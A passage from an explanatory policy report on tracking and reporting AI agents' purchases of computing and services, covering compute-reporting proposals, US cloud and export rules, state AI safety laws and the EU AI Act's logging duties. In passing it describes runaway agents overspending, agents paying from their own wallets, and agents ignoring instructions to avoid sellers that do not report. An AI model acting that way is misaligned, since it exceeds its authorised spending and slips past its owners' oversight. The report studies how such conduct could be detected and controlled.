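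Heim and colleagues designed the proposal for work costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, not for agents, so a $10,000 overrun would fall far below its threshold. It also excluded services that sell access to ready-made models, through which agents buy much of their AI. But it did anticipate that a developer could avoid scrutiny by dividing a training run among several providers, each of which would see only part of it. Heim and colleagues therefore wanted providers to report in a standard form so that somebody could add up the figures. They also wanted the scheme to cover companies that use their own data centres, which would have included OpenAI in July 2026. They offered the proposal as a concept to debate.

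### Identifying cloud customers in the United States

The US government had already started on the identity checks. Executive Order 13984 required the Commerce Secretary to propose rules that would make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, according to the rule-making notice reproduced by Justia (2024). The department's proposal, published on 29 January 2024, would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers and keep records, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. The companies would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks.

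The proposal appears to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not final in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The proposal also relied on a second order, 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Unless the department has since finished the rule, US cloud companies have no such general duty to identify their customers. The proposed rule would not have covered American customers anyway, so it would not have helped trace an American firm's agent.

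The US government has continued to require identity checks through export controls. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reported in February that the government was imposing them country by country or deal by deal. A broader rule took effect on 19 November. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop anyone from getting round limits on chip shipments by renting the chips in a third country.

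Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US rule that requires suppliers to get a licence if they know that their advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined power, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

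In practice, operators must find out who ultimately owns their customers and add up the computing they provide to those customers across linked sites. This is a limited, legally required form of usage accounting. It measures how much computing a customer can access but not what an agent does with it, and it doesn't cover an agent working for a company in Ohio.

### What AI safety laws require

Three American states have passed similar laws for developers of the most advanced models, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The texts are AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. The European Union's AI Act instead bases its rules on what a system is for.

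| Law | Main duties | Usage records |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | No duty |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours and a statement of ownership and contacts | No duty |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No duty, but an auditor may see them if they are needed for the audit |
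| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Automatic logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months | Logs of events, not necessarily of consumption |

The state laws' provisions on frameworks, incident reports and audits do not require anyone to keep or share usage records. They apply to the developer of a model, not to a firm that runs an agent on it or a company that sells computing to the agent. Their reporting thresholds are also high. All three laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, which is 100,000 times the $10,000 overrun. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it causes death or injury.

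Usage records could still support these laws by helping developers discover incidents. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. A developer with poor records may discover an incident late or never, and the deadline would then do little to ensure prompt reporting.

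European law comes closest to requiring usage records. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 19 AI Act*, requires a system's provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and credit, and until August 2028 for a further group.

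A compliant log might show when a system assessed a loan application but not how many tokens it used. Spending a lot of money also does not make an agent high-risk under the Act. The two articles make the system's provider responsible for recording and storing events, but they do not create an exchange of records between sellers.

### Objections to sharing the records

Usage records can reveal commercial secrets. A rival that saw an AI company's computing use rise tenfold could guess that a new model was coming. OpenAI withheld its agents' budgets from the July investigators' report for a similar reason. This matters little when a seller reports only to its customer, which already has a right to know what it bought, but it becomes a serious concern once a clearing house or public authority holds the records. One remedy appears in the Illinois law, under which auditors get access to the material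 they need but may have to read it on the developer's premises without taking copies.

When the principal is an individual, the records are personal data. Heim and colleagues argue that privacy law is less of an obstacle to their scheme because European rules protect people much more than companies. That argument works for large training runs, but not for a person whose agent orders medicine and books clinic appointments, because four payments could reveal an illness. The changing identifiers recommended in the usage-accounting draft would reduce this risk but make it harder to add up one agent's spending.

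A related worry is that nearly everyone under observation would be innocent. A government with a database of all agents' purchases could search it for journalists or political opponents as easily as for runaway agents. This is a very strong objection to a central public database, but it hardly applies to a firm that watches its own agents. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the danger of government overreach and suggest that providers should usually keep the records and hand them over only when existing law requires it. A public authority could also start from aggregate figures, as carriers are meant to do with permanent roaming, and request detailed records only when it found a reason in those figures.

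Reporting would cost small sellers a larger share of their revenue. If a connection to a clearing house cost $20,000 a year, it would take 10% of the revenue of a data vendor with sales of $200,000, but only 0.002% of the revenue of a company with sales of $1 billion. The state laws apply many of their duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a usage scheme could also exempt small sellers. But an agent could then spend $90 a day at each of 50 exempt sellers, or $4,500 a day in total, without any of them reporting it.

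Cutting off an agent by mistake could do more damage than the overspending that cut-offs are meant to prevent. An agent that schedules operations for a hospital might triple its use during an emergency, which is the worst time to block it. Asking the owner first would avoid most such mistakes, and slowing an account down does less harm than closing it. Sellers need to be liable both for misuse they fail to stop and for honest work they interrupt. If they were liable only for the misuse, they would cut off too many customers.

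Competition law is the hardest of these problems for a clearing house, because its members would include rivals. If two model providers could each see what the other charged a shared customer, they could stop undercutting each other without communicating. A clearing house can reduce this risk by sending each home organisation only its own totals and never showing one seller another's figures. Regulators would probably still take an interest. In 2024, Heim and colleagues noted that American and British authorities were already examining partnerships between AI companies and cloud providers. However, Heim and colleagues expected their own scheme to have a limited effect on competition because it covered so few companies.

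AI companies already face a lawsuit over alleged coordination. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The suit does not concern usage records, and an allegation does not establish that anyone broke the law. But companies sued over public statements will be cautious about a shared database of their customers, and their lawyers may want guidance from regulators before the companies join one.

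### Sellers that refuse to join

Buyers could press reluctant sellers to join the reporting scheme by letting their agents buy only from companies that report usage promptly. Suppose joining costs a seller $50,000 a year and it keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of serving customers. Joining then pays if it wins or keeps about $83,000 of sales a year. A seller with $1 million in annual sales to agents would reach that point once buyers who insist on reporting made up just over 8% of those sales. GLEIF similarly argues that systems for establishing trust in agents need to give companies a commercial reason to adopt them, without tying those companies to one platform.

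A few large companies could speed this up through their standard terms. A cloud provider could require resellers to pass on usage reports, and a card network could require the same of merchants that accept payments from agents. A small firm has little chance of negotiating such terms alone. However, if rival sellers agreed to shut out anyone who did not report, the agreement could break competition law, so it is safer for each company to set its own conditions.

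Contracts could be enough for runaway tasks. The firm wants the reports and the seller wants the firm's business, so they can agree on a deadline and on who pays when a report is late. They would not need a new law, or a clearing house if the firm can add up its sellers' reports itself.

Contracts are much less effective against unauthorised use. A seller has no contract with the owner of a stolen card, or with any home organisation when an agent pays from its own wallet. Some sellers might advertise that they do not report, which would attract the agents that most need watching. A firm can forbid its agent to use such sellers, but only a technical block on payments and connections will stop an agent that ignores the instruction.

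A law could require every seller in a country to report. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work may then move to countries with looser rules, and they consider international adoption essential to their scheme. They had large training runs in mind, which need thousands of chips in one place. But an agent that only buys model calls can switch to a foreign seller in seconds.
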